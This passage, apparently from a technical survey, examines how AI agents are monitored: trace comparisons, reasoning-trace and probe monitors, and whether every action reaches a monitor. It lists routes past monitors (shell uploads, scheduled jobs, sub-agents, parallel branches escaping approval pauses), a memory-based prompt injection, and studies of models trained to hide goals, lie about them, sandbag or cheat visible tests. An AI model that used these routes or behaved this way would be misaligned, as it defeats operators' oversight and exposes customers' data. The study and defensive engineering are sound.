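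A rule that a monitor can check in one run may miss violations of the policy it replaces. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a firm in which one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to the trading desk. If the firm requires that the messages not depend on the documents, a monitor has to compare several runs. If it requires that no information derived from the documents reach the desk, a single record is enough, provided it tracks where each message came from. But a record of copied and summarised text would not show that an agent sent a harmless message only when the deal was going badly, even though that message depends on the documents.

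Comparing recorded runs doesn't settle every policy either. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) consider a rule that every run must have a different possible run that looks the same to an outsider. A run that has no match yet may get one later, and even if every run so far has a match, the next may not. They proved that for a large class of rules of this form, no finite collection of runs can establish either compliance or a violation.

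They address this with *grey-box* monitoring, in which the monitor is given some information about the runs the system can produce. They applied it to data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only the data it uses. The monitor gathers possible violations from actual runs, and a solver then analyses the program to check whether each one holds for all the relevant inputs. If the analysis isn't precise enough, the monitor reports that it can't decide. This kind of analysis suits ordinary code much better than the weights of a large language model, but much of an agent is ordinary code. If a fixed formula accepts or refuses refunds based only on the price and the date of purchase, the company can verify from the code that health notes don't affect the decision.

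### Several runs or access to the model

Comparing runs doesn't require access to the model's internal state. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes a monitor that works entirely from recorded traces, without access to the program's implementation, and reports the traces that demonstrate a violation. Yildirim likewise needed only to change what the user wrote and observe what the agent did.

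A recording of the model's internal state does not replace the second run either. Activations from a run with the health note show what the model computed in that run. To find out what it would have done without the note, someone has to remove the note, or alter the activations that represent it, and let the computation continue, which is another run. The complete model does determine how likely it is to give each answer to any input, but someone who has the weights may still need to run the model many times to work out those probabilities.

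Access to the model matters more for explaining why the note has an effect. Yildirim lists several possible explanations. The model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful, a safety filter may react to certain words, or the extra sentence may change how much weight the model gives to its instructions. Each could produce the same refusal rates. In a small follow-up with three models, mentions of a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect, which suggests that the cause may be specific to mental health but doesn't identify it. A company that forbids any effect of the note doesn't need to know the cause, but one that allows extra care for vulnerable customers while forbidding prejudice against them does, and may have to look inside the model to find it.

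Repeated runs are also less reliable if the agent can recognise them, because, as Xu acknowledges, it can then behave well during the test. An agent that ignored health notes only when it received the same request many times would pass the company's audit and go on refusing real customers.

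## The case for looking inside the model

Repeated runs can show that a health note changes an agent's decisions, but not why. Some policies are directly about such facts hidden inside the agent. For example, a company may want to forbid its agent from deceiving staff, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or concealing a problem it has detected.

Suppose two office agents each attach ten customers' addresses to the email to Dana. One has misjudged what an accountant needs, and the other is trying to pass customer data to outsiders. Both produce the same trace, and a rule against customer data leaving the company rightly stops both. But the company still needs to know which agent it has, because a clearer instruction may correct the first, while the second may look for another way to get the data out. Those who want to look inside the model argue that, under policies like these, an agent's actions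 may reveal its intent only when it is too late.

### A camera that shows a safe diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The system contains a learned predictor that takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and both could produce the same reassuring video.

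But the predictor has to predict what the camera will show. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because somebody will have tampered with the camera, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere, so the model contains the information missing from the video. In the same-trace test, the two runs have the same trace but different internal states.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fake the footage from all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering. Its example is tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes and reproduce the results that almost any experiment on the real objects would give. The centre deliberately uses extreme cases because it looks for methods that work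 even in the worst case.

The argument covers only facts that a model must represent to do its task. A predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but an agent can send out customer data without representing this as a breach. The office agent that misjudged what Dana needed might show no internal sign that anything was wrong.

Extracting the information is also difficult. One could train an extra part of the model, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But a reporter that translates what the predictor represents into human terms would fit this training data only as well as one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree when the tampering is too subtle for people to detect, which is when the company needs the reporter. If people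 mislabel some training examples, training even favours the second reporter, because it copies their mistakes.

### Four levels of access

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access to a model's reasoning. "Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.

| Level | What the monitor receives | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
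|---|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | activations and the causal paths through them | that the model represents certain information and, after experiments that alter it, that the output depends on it | whether the monitor can judge the behaviour correctly |
| Raw reasoning trace | the text the model writes before it answers or acts | which plans and reasons the model wrote down | whether they reflect the computation |
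| Processed reasoning trace | a provider's summary or filtered version | which reasons the summary mentions | whether the summary omits doubts and changes of mind, or adds coherence |
| User-facing explanation | the account in an interface or report | what the user was told | whether the account favours persuasion over accuracy |

A monitor with access to a model's reasoning trace can't be sure that the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the output. Even if the trace is faithful, the monitor may not be able to use it. Li and colleagues illustrate both problems.

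In their first study, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect whether the reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes achieved an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. But classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had written. To test whether the stated reasoning affected the model's verdict, the researchers removed the activation pattern that one probe relied on. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, which is modest evidence that the reasoning had an effect.

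A jury of three language models then graded the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, yet it matched the human grade for only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, the model claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character. The jury misjudged evidence it already had, so more access would not have helped it.

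In the second study, factual questions included a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor with access to the reasoning trace correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. Most traces mentioned the expert, yet seven experiments on the model's activations did not find a compact mechanism through which the claim affected the answer. The monitor's perfect score therefore didn't show that the traces were faithful, or even that the monitor needed them.

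### What a reasoning trace adds

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a reasoning trace can help. Let X be the request, Z the reasoning trace and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as cheating on a test. Let δ be the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor receives Z as well as X. Then

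0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about Y beyond what X already reveals. If this is 0.005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the trace can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

A trace can reveal a lot about an action without revealing anything about the property. For example, the office agent might reason at length about whether to address Dana formally, which would help a monitor predict the email's wording but not whether the email contained customer data. Even an informative trace may not help a real monitor, because the monitor can misread the reasoning or, like the jury, misjudge it.

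In this model, Y depends only on the request and the resulting action, so an ideal monitor with a full record of both would not need the agent's reasoning. A monitor that receives only `FileRead, Send` might need it badly, because the reasoning trace could restore a fact that the abstraction dropped, such as the agent's plan to attach the largest accounts. The case for reading the trace is stronger for policies about an agent's purpose, because even a full record of actions may not determine whether the agent complied.

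Several recent evaluations build on tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Monitoring Monitorability* in 2025. As *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains, the tests take three forms:

- *Intervention* tests change the input, check whether the model's behaviour changes and ask whether a monitor can detect the corresponding change in reasoning.
- *Process* tests use problems with a known set of possible solution paths and ask the monitor which path the model took.
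- *Outcome-property* tests ask the monitor for evidence that the model used a known property of the output in reaching its decision.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to score an intervention test. The evaluators draw 30 responses with the change and 30 without it, and keep only prompts on which the change has a clear effect. They then score the monitor on new responses, because chance may have exaggerated the effect in the responses used to select the prompts. The score, g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.72.

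Comparisons with monitors that see only actions give mixed results. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. Monitors given only the final answers did much worse than monitors given the reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning connected the answer to a hint in the prompt, but the answer did not mention that connection. However, the actions in this study were written answers, and an agent's commands may leave more evidence.

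*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitoring with and without access to the reasoning of agents that use tools. Access improved detection when an agent mentioned its hidden task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. The paper still used actions alone as its main setting, because the reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. In *A False Average* (2026), which studied agents that cheated on programming tests, the actions were nearly always enough. A monitor that saw none of the reasoning caught 37 of 38 cheating runs by one agent, and all 68 and all 21 by two others. However, that monitor could read the agents' actions in detail. The evidence would have disappeared if the record had reduced each command to the word "Shell".

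The reasoning can also be more misleading than the action. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with two visible tests and a third that it never saw. They rewarded it both for passing the visible tests and for reasoning that a monitor approved. In one example, the trained model's reasoning described a general solution, but its code returned the expected answers to the two visible tests. The monitor approved the reasoning, although the cheating was visible in the code. They also found that reasoning can become uninformative even when the model isn't rewarded for a monitor's approval. Rewarding a closer connection between the reasoning and the output helped prevent this in their experiments, but it doesn't ensure that the model will write down any particular fact a monitor needs.

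OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Future monitors may therefore have less useful reasoning to read, which is one reason researchers are interested in activations.

### Probes and text monitors on the same runs

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with monitors that read text in *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the last reply contained a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be false. Context or common knowledge was enough to settle each label. For example, a tool might return one result and the model report another.

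The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden second task. One benchmark, SHADE-Arena, supplied 700 runs per agent, and another, BashArena, supplied 3,140. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No" and then "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions and the results, but not its reasoning or its operator's instructions.

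| Benchmark | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of the best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The differences in AUROC are small, but AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, and a company would choose one with few false alarms. When both monitors were set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards than a text monitor running Kimi K3, another large language model. Probes also cost much less to run than large text monitors.

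These results probably overstate the advantage a company would get. The researchers set each threshold using the same runs on which they measured detection, so the 1% might not hold on new tasks. The agents also received their hidden task as a written instruction. The text monitors could not read it, but it was available to the computation that the probes examined. An agent that acquired a hidden goal in training would have no such instruction in its context. Probes were also not always better. On SHADE-Arena runs by Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol as a text monitor caught more than any probe at the 1% setting when the researchers counted as alarms any requests that it refused or its provider blocked.

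### The same denial, true and false

Activations have a clearer advantage when the text alone isn't enough to answer the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. When the reasoning was removed, a monitor reading only the text could not tell which denials were lies.

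One version steered business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs. The probe caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the other. This is direct evidence that internal state can distinguish cases that look the same in a trace.

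A simpler measure also separated them without using activations, by comparing how likely the model was to admit a falsehood with how likely it was to deny one. Its median AUROC over the eight versions was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. It still needs the model's output probabilities, which a record of actions also lacks.

The probe flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs model's denials when customers on the free plan asked about its goal. The model behaved normally with these customers, and the researchers suggest that in this role it may not believe it has the goal. A probe that looks for statements the model believes to be false would then have nothing to detect, even though the same model would promote Bird Labs to the next business customer. Testing a model in one role before deployment could miss a goal that appears only in another.

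The true answer can be uncertain in such experiments. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that some models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The version with an AUROC of 63% may be one of them. It was trained to underperform in mathematics and deny doing so, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that it did not always believe it had this goal. When its context included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%. *Did you lie?* also reports that earlier probes were ineffective when tested on hidden goals, so success depends heavily on the probe's training data and design.

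A probe can also learn the wrong distinction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes supposed deception detectors that mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Probes built with a standard set of prompts did poorly across varied examples of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) notes that detection varies with the setting and the type of lie, and cautions against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. An organisation therefore has to test a probe on the particular kind of deception it wants to detect.

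### Using a probe alongside an action monitor

The theory of internal monitoring so far concerns accuracy. Anwar and colleagues extend their bound to a monitor that has the activations, Z_L, as well as the request and the textual reasoning, Z_T. The best possible accuracy with activations exceeds the best possible accuracy without them by at most

√(2 I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T)).

The activations can improve the monitor only if they add information about the property. The bound limits how much they can improve it, but doesn't guarantee that any monitor achieves that improvement or catches every violation.

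David and colleagues' theorem about alignment contracts is stronger than any result from the probe experiments because, given its assumptions about events, it holds whatever the agent proposes. A detection rate of 94% applies only to the tested model on cases similar to those in the test, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model.

A company can still combine a contract monitor with a probe. If an action needs approval from both, the contract's guarantee still holds, because the probe can only block more actions. The company would lose the guarantee if it let a low probe score override the contract, for instance by allowing an email with customer data because the agent seemed honest.

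Even as an additional check, a probe can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice errors may cluster in a few runs, which would lower that share, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms could be a problem in real deployments. A company might therefore use the probe to select runs for human review rather than to block actions automatically.

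Many companies can't run a probe because they rent a model from a provider that doesn't give them its activations or raw reasoning. They may receive a summary of the reasoning, but Li and colleagues warn that it can leave out the doubts and corrections a monitor would need. A company could instead run a model whose weights are public, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, or ask the provider to run the probe and report the result. If the provider runs the probe, the company has to trust the provider's choice of probe and threshold, whereas it can set and test the rules on its own mail server.

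## Whether every consequential action reaches the monitor

Rules on a company's mail server apply only to email that goes through that server. If the agent can get a file out another way, even good rules won't stop it. Schneider's rule against any Send after a FileRead has the same weakness, because it works only if the definition of Send includes every way of sending. Provenance labels and comparisons between runs have it too, since they also rely on records of what the agent did.

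The office agent could get a file to an outsider by

- calling the email tool, as the company intended;
- running a shell command that uploads the file to a website;
- starting a second program from the shell, which keeps running after the command has finished and uploads the file later;
- running a script that opens its own network connection, without using any mail or upload program;
- saving the file in a shared folder that another program copies to an outside firm;
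- handing the job to a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts to do part of its work;
- asking a remote service to send the file, for example as an attachment to a calendar invitation.

An action can also take effect long after the agent has finished. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe an attacker who emails an agent a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later its owner asks it to set up the health check, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address. Because a scheduling program runs the job, a monitor that watches only the agent's own process receives no event when the job runs, and has to catch the agent creating it.

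OpenClaw, the open-source agent in this example, can ask its owner to approve shell commands. According to Maloyan and Namiot, that check does not cover the tools that schedule jobs, write to memory or create new skills. They propose treating an action as consequential if its effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session or changes something that someone else will later read. This definition covers the scheduled job and the shared folder, though neither looks like sending something.

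### Actions that get past an approval step

Many agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, have a simple built-in monitor that pauses the run before a sensitive action until a person approves it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether any actions still run during the pause in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. Five of the six can pause before an action, and in all five another action went ahead during the pause.

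This happens because frameworks run several branches of a task at the same time. Suppose one branch of the office agent's workflow asks the employee for approval while another emails Dana. The framework pauses only the first branch, so Dana already has the email when the employee clicks "reject". In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

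To find out which actions escape, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step.

| Where the action was | Actions that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| on a parallel branch, in the same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| on a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| after the approval, on a path leading from it | 0 of 363 |

An approval step in LangGraph therefore holds back whatever comes after it. But people may mistake a pause in one branch for a pause of the whole run, which Khan argues the frameworks' documentation leads them to expect.

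Khan tested four models, with 300 runs each, on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce the problem. The consequential action escaped the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. It escaped every time a model requested it together with a harmless action, such as a lookup. But the test workflow made this almost inevitable, because it put the consequential action on a branch beside the pause instead of after it. The count of 215 therefore mainly reflects how often the models requested the two actions together.

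On ordinary tasks, the models rarely requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. Khan examined 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did. When a task naturally involved two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. The frameworks don't separate such actions, so a company that relies on a model to request them one at a time could lose this protection when it changes models.

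Cancelling a run was also unreliable. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could complete its action after the framework reported the run cancelled. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, such as cancelled work that continued and completed steps that ran again. None described an action that took effect while a person was deciding whether to allow it, so the evidence for that failure comes only from the experiments.

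### Wrappers, proxies and the operating system

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A developer wraps each tool in about 20 lines of code, which submit the action to SoundGate and perform it only if SoundGate releases it. Branches can still run in parallel, but an email on one branch now waits for a decision. In the same 1,200 runs, no consequential action bypassed SoundGate. In 20 customer-service conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each.

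These results cover only wrapped tools. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it still works normally, but its actions never reach SoundGate and nobody gets an error message. Security engineers call this *failing open*. Khan notes that finding every tool that needs a wrapper in a real codebase is the main burden of using the system.

The problem is worse when an agent has a shell tool, because it can then write and run new programs. A wrapper around the shell can check the command that starts a script, but not each connection the script then makes. Khan argues that hidden instructions in a document can only make an agent choose among the tools it already has, and cannot create a new path around the gate, but a script may provide such a path.

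Khan compares several ways to ensure that actions reach the gate. A *linter*, a program that scans source code for mistakes, can look for unwrapped tools. The other methods use the operating system to restrict what a tool's process can do, whether or not the tool is wrapped.

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| wrapper | tools that developers have wrapped | tools that they forgot |
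| linter | direct calls to listed tools | calls chosen while the program runs, and calls inside other people's code |
| isolated network | all network traffic from the process | shared files, messages to other local programs, shared memory |
| address checks in the kernel | connections and messages to any address except the gate's | the same as for an isolated network |
| limits on system calls and file writing | the local channels that the rules restrict | any channel that the rules leave open |

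The isolated network is a Linux *network namespace*, which gives a process its own view of the network. Here, the process can reach only the gate, which is on the same machine. The address checks are small programs loaded into the Linux kernel using eBPF, and they block any attempt to connect or send a message to an address other than the gate's. On some kernels, a process may be able to avoid these checks through io_uring, a newer interface for input and output, so Khan suggests blocking that interface as well.

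Under either of these network restrictions, a tool that someone forgot to wrap *fails closed*, meaning that the kernel blocks its connection to the outside and the tool fails with an error. Somebody notices the mistake the first time they use the tool, and no data leaves in the meantime.

Khan calls these two restrictions *network-complete*, meaning that every effect the process has over the network must go through the gate. They are not *environment-complete*, which would mean that every effect of any kind must go through it. In the office, an isolated network would stop a script from uploading `summary.txt`. But the script could still save the file in the shared folder, and a program the restriction doesn't cover would then copy the folder, including the customers' addresses, to the outside firm over the network.

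Khan considers this a small gap for the actions in the study, such as emails, payments and software deployments, because these all go over the network. A company whose programs exchange files would need to close the local channels too. In one test, an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, contact another local program and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without further restrictions and failed under *seccomp*, a Linux filter on system calls.

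Blocking every file write would also stop the office agent from creating `summary.txt` for legitimate use. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, can allow writes in one working folder and block them elsewhere, as it did in Khan's test. The company would then have to check that no other program sends files from that folder to outsiders.

Khan also ran all five Python frameworks inside the isolated network. SoundGate passed its tests there, and the kernel refused connections from unwrapped tools. These runs used scripted agents that needed no outside service, whereas a working agent has to reach a mail server and usually a model provider. If the company adds the mail server to the permitted addresses, a script can connect to it without going through the gate. To prevent this, a trusted program outside the confined process has to make the connection for the agent.

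A proxy can ensure that the agent's actions reach the monitor if, as in *Mandato*, the real tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. Keeping the mail password in the proxy, where the agent can't read it, has a similar effect. But both measures work only for servers that restrict access. A public website may accept an upload from anyone, so the company still needs the operating system to block direct connections.

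None of these restrictions apply to another company's computers. If the proxy lets the agent create a calendar invitation, the calendar service sends it, and nothing on the office's machine can intercept the sending. The monitor therefore has to treat the request to the service as the Send.

### Limits that follow a tool's processes

An isolated network applies the same restriction to every task. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes setting new limits for each tool call, so that the decision to allow a call also determines what the programs started by that call can do.

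1. Fixed rules check the call and its arguments. If they can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person to confirm.
2. A privileged program lists the files, network addresses and domain-name lookups that the call may use.
3. It installs this list in the kernel, using eBPF, before the tool starts. Every process that the tool starts inherits the same limits.
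4. If any of these processes tries to go beyond the list, the program pauses it.

For the command that sorts the sales file, the list could allow reading `sales/q3.csv` and writing `summary.txt`, but no network access. A hidden upload in the script would then fail, even if the script started a second program to do it. A wrapper that checked only the text of the command would have missed the upload.

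The email to Dana needs a wider list that includes the attachment and the mail server. If the earlier check approves that call, the kernel limits won't stop the customers' addresses from leaving. A scheduled job is also a problem because the scheduler starts it, so it would not inherit the tool's limits. The list would have to prevent the tool from creating the job.

Zou and colleagues call the boundary "architecturally non-bypassable", but they argue this from the design rather than from tests. Their argument assumes that the agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three components that the system controls. They acknowledge that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps credentials or direct file access outside these components. The kernel limits apply to what a tool does after it has started, so they are not evidence that the agent has no other way to act.

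### Sub-agents and the moment of the check

A sub-agent could offer a way around the monitor if it had tools that its parent lacked or if nobody checked its calls. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, presents a system that gives each sub-agent a copy of its parent's permission gate and a restricted set of tools:

T_child = (T_parent ∩ T_profile ∩ T_call) \ D.

T_parent is the set of tools available to the parent. T_profile contains the tools allowed for the sub-agent's role, T_call contains those allowed for this task, and D contains those forbidden for the role. The result can never include a tool that the parent doesn't have.

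Yu tested this with one case under each of two conditions. With the copied gate and restricted tools in place, the system blocked an unauthorised action, and the sub-agent could see none of five tools that might have let it escape its limits. With both protections removed, the action went ahead and the sub-agent could see all five tools. Since Yu removed the protections together, the test doesn't show how much each one contributes, and one case per condition is too few to show how reliable they are.

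A second test covered five routes to the same kind of change: a built-in file tool, the shell, an alias for a tool, an external tool server and a plugin. The gate decided correctly in all ten cases, one permitted and one forbidden for each route. But Yu asked only for the gate's decision and never ran the actions, so the test doesn't establish that an action on one of these routes has to wait for the gate. Yu also points out that the gate depends on tools declaring their effects correctly.

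Restricting a sub-agent's tools does not isolate it from the rest of the machine. The parent agent and the sub-agent run on the same computer and may share its network and credentials, so a harmful program that either one starts could affect the other.

Copying the gate may also not be enough for rules that depend on earlier actions. Suppose the parent reads the sales file and then asks a sub-agent to email Dana. If the sub-agent's copy of Schneider's two-state machine starts in "no file read", it allows the email because it has no record of the parent's read, even though both actions reached a monitor. The company would need to give the sub-agent's monitor the current state of the parent's monitor, or have one monitor receive both agents' events.

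Even when an action reaches the right monitor, the situation may change between the check and the action. A companion program to *Metis* lets an agent control the mouse and keyboard. Before each click or keystroke, it checks which application is in front and whether the agent may act there. To save time, it can reuse the answer for 250 milliseconds. If another window comes to the front in that time, a click that the monitor approved for a notes application might land on an email program's "send" button. Yu reports this weakness but does not remove it. The tests covered the rules for each type of application and what happens when the lookup fails, but not whether clicks reach the intended window.

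### Why proofs assume complete mediation

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for high-risk actions, such as bank transfers, that would prevent a change between the check and the action. The system first fixes every detail of the action, including the recipient and amount, and checks it against the policy and the required evidence. If the action passes, the system can issue a permission, called a *grant*, which works once and only for that exact action. The final check, the use of the grant and the action must happen as one indivisible step.

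Their main result on enforcement can be stated as

Executed(x) ⟹ there is a verified approval for x and a grant for x that this execution used up.

Executed(x) means that action x took place through the system's official interface. The proof starts from the assumption that every such action requires the successful use of a grant. Under the rules, a grant can be used only if it is unused and belongs to a verified approval for exactly the same action. Therefore, if Executed(x) is true, both the approval and the grant must have existed.

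The first step of this proof is complete mediation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails without it. If a program can make a bank transfer by another path, it can do so without approval or a grant. They also have to assume that the program carrying out the transfer does exactly what the grant describes.

In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the software prevents a grant from being used twice. But every attempt went through the official interface, so the trials could not show whether another path to the same effect existed.

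Complete mediation is hard to prove because a proof covers only the paths in its model. Whether an office computer has a path to the mail server that bypasses the monitor depends on its installed programs, stored passwords and network settings. Proving that no such path exists would require an accurate model of all of these, updated whenever the company installed new software. David and colleagues' theorem about alignment contracts leaves complete mediation to whoever deploys the monitor.

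Khan's verification of SoundGate makes it more likely that SoundGate decides correctly about the actions it receives, but does not establish that every consequential action reaches it. Khan describes that condition, known as complete mediation, as "an assumption, not a guarantee". Automated tools proved properties of a model of SoundGate and checked about 75 million of its possible states. Further tests compared the model with the working program over 12 million operations and found no differences. The process also exposed two errors that earlier tests had missed, including one that could release the same action twice.

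Maloyan and Namiot prove that their monitor is sound if ten points in the agent's software report every relevant read and write. Their published code covers five of the ten, mainly for scheduled jobs, so the theorem does not yet apply to a complete agent. If the monitor detects that it can't list everything that influenced an action, for instance because a skill ran somewhere it could not observe, it refuses the action.

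With restrictions in the operating system, the company no longer has to trust that developers wrapped every tool and that no script can act on its own. It still has to trust that the kernel enforces its rules and that those rules cover every channel out of the process. This assumption is easier to check because engineers can test each channel they know about, as Khan did, although passing these tests doesn't prove that there are no other channels.

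The assumption is therefore more plausible for some agents than for others. If the office agent has no shell, runs in a confined process and can reach the outside only through a proxy, the company has a short list of channels to check. If the agent has a shell on an employee's laptop, with the employee's passwords, files and network access, it can use nearly every channel the employee can, and the company has little reason to believe that a wrapper around the email tool covers them all.

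## Whether events are described in the policy's terms

Even if the company has closed every side channel and the monitor receives everything the office agent does, the monitor still has to recognise what it receives. The policy concerns customer data leaving the company, but the record contains tool names, command lines or system calls, with no mention of customer data. Somebody has to define which operations count as customer data leaving, and a mistake in that definition can let a leak through even if the rest of the monitor works perfectly.

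### One file read in three records

The office agent can read the sales file in several ways, and a monitor can record the reading at several levels.

| Level | What the monitor might receive | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool call | `read_file`, with the path `sales/q3.csv` | which file the agent asked for | whether the tool opens only that file |
| shell command | `python summarise.py` | which program the agent started | which files the program opens |
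| system calls | `openat` on `sales/q3.csv`, then `read` | that a process opened the file and took data from it | whether the data affected anything, and why the agent wanted them |

The name of a tool call or command may not match what its code does. In a test of *VIGIL*, an agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`. The script's attempt to set a password had no effect, so it created an unencrypted archive, and it then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between archiving and deletion. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record contained neither, and the monitor missed the violation.

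A monitor can also mistake a tool call for an approval because of the tool's name. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded attacks through monitors that require approval before a risky action. In one attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted something. The monitor raised no alarm because it counted the first call, whose name contained "confirm", as an approval. Neither event showed whether a person had agreed.

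A script can't open a file without a system call, but system calls don't show what an operation is for. Listing the folders on a disk can produce hundreds of system calls, and network calls contain only a numerical address. Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, gets the web address and the content of a request from a separate proxy. So far, the proxy decrypts only traffic to the simulated services in Tether's tests. On any other encrypted connection, Tether can identify the destination and which files the process had read, but not what the process sent.

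### How operations become events

*VIGIL* starts from tool calls and gives different forms of the same operation one name. For example, reading a sales file produces the same event whether the agent uses a file tool, a shell command or one field of a larger request. The event records the arguments, part of the output and whether the operation succeeded. The software finds the arguments in a command line by using a catalogue of common commands and analysing the code of scripts supplied with the task.

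These fields may be needed to tell whether a run complied. In one of *VIGIL*'s tests, the instructions for a Databricks tool required the agent to stop if the installed version was too old. The agent checked the version, got a result that didn't meet the requirement, and carried on. If the event had recorded only the version check, the run would have appeared to comply.

Rules may also need to connect events through a shared value. In another run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. It then validated the final output, although the rule required it to validate the estimate before using it. The rule in *VIGIL* has the form

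for every event e that uses a value x, there is an earlier event e′ that validates the same x.

A monitor can check a rule that links two events by a shared value only if both events include that value. When the researchers removed the arguments from events, the share of violations caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the share of harmless runs wrongly flagged rose from 10.0% to 16.2%.

With the arguments, the system caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that read the complete traces caught 48 violations and wrongly flagged 5 harmless runs. But for part of this test, the researchers selected runs whose documentation stated an enforceable rule, so the results don't show how many rules in ordinary documentation the system could handle.

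Tether starts from system calls, so it has to work out the action from what a process did. It keeps track of the files that each process has read and applies rules such as these:

| What the process does | Action that Tether infers |
|---|---|
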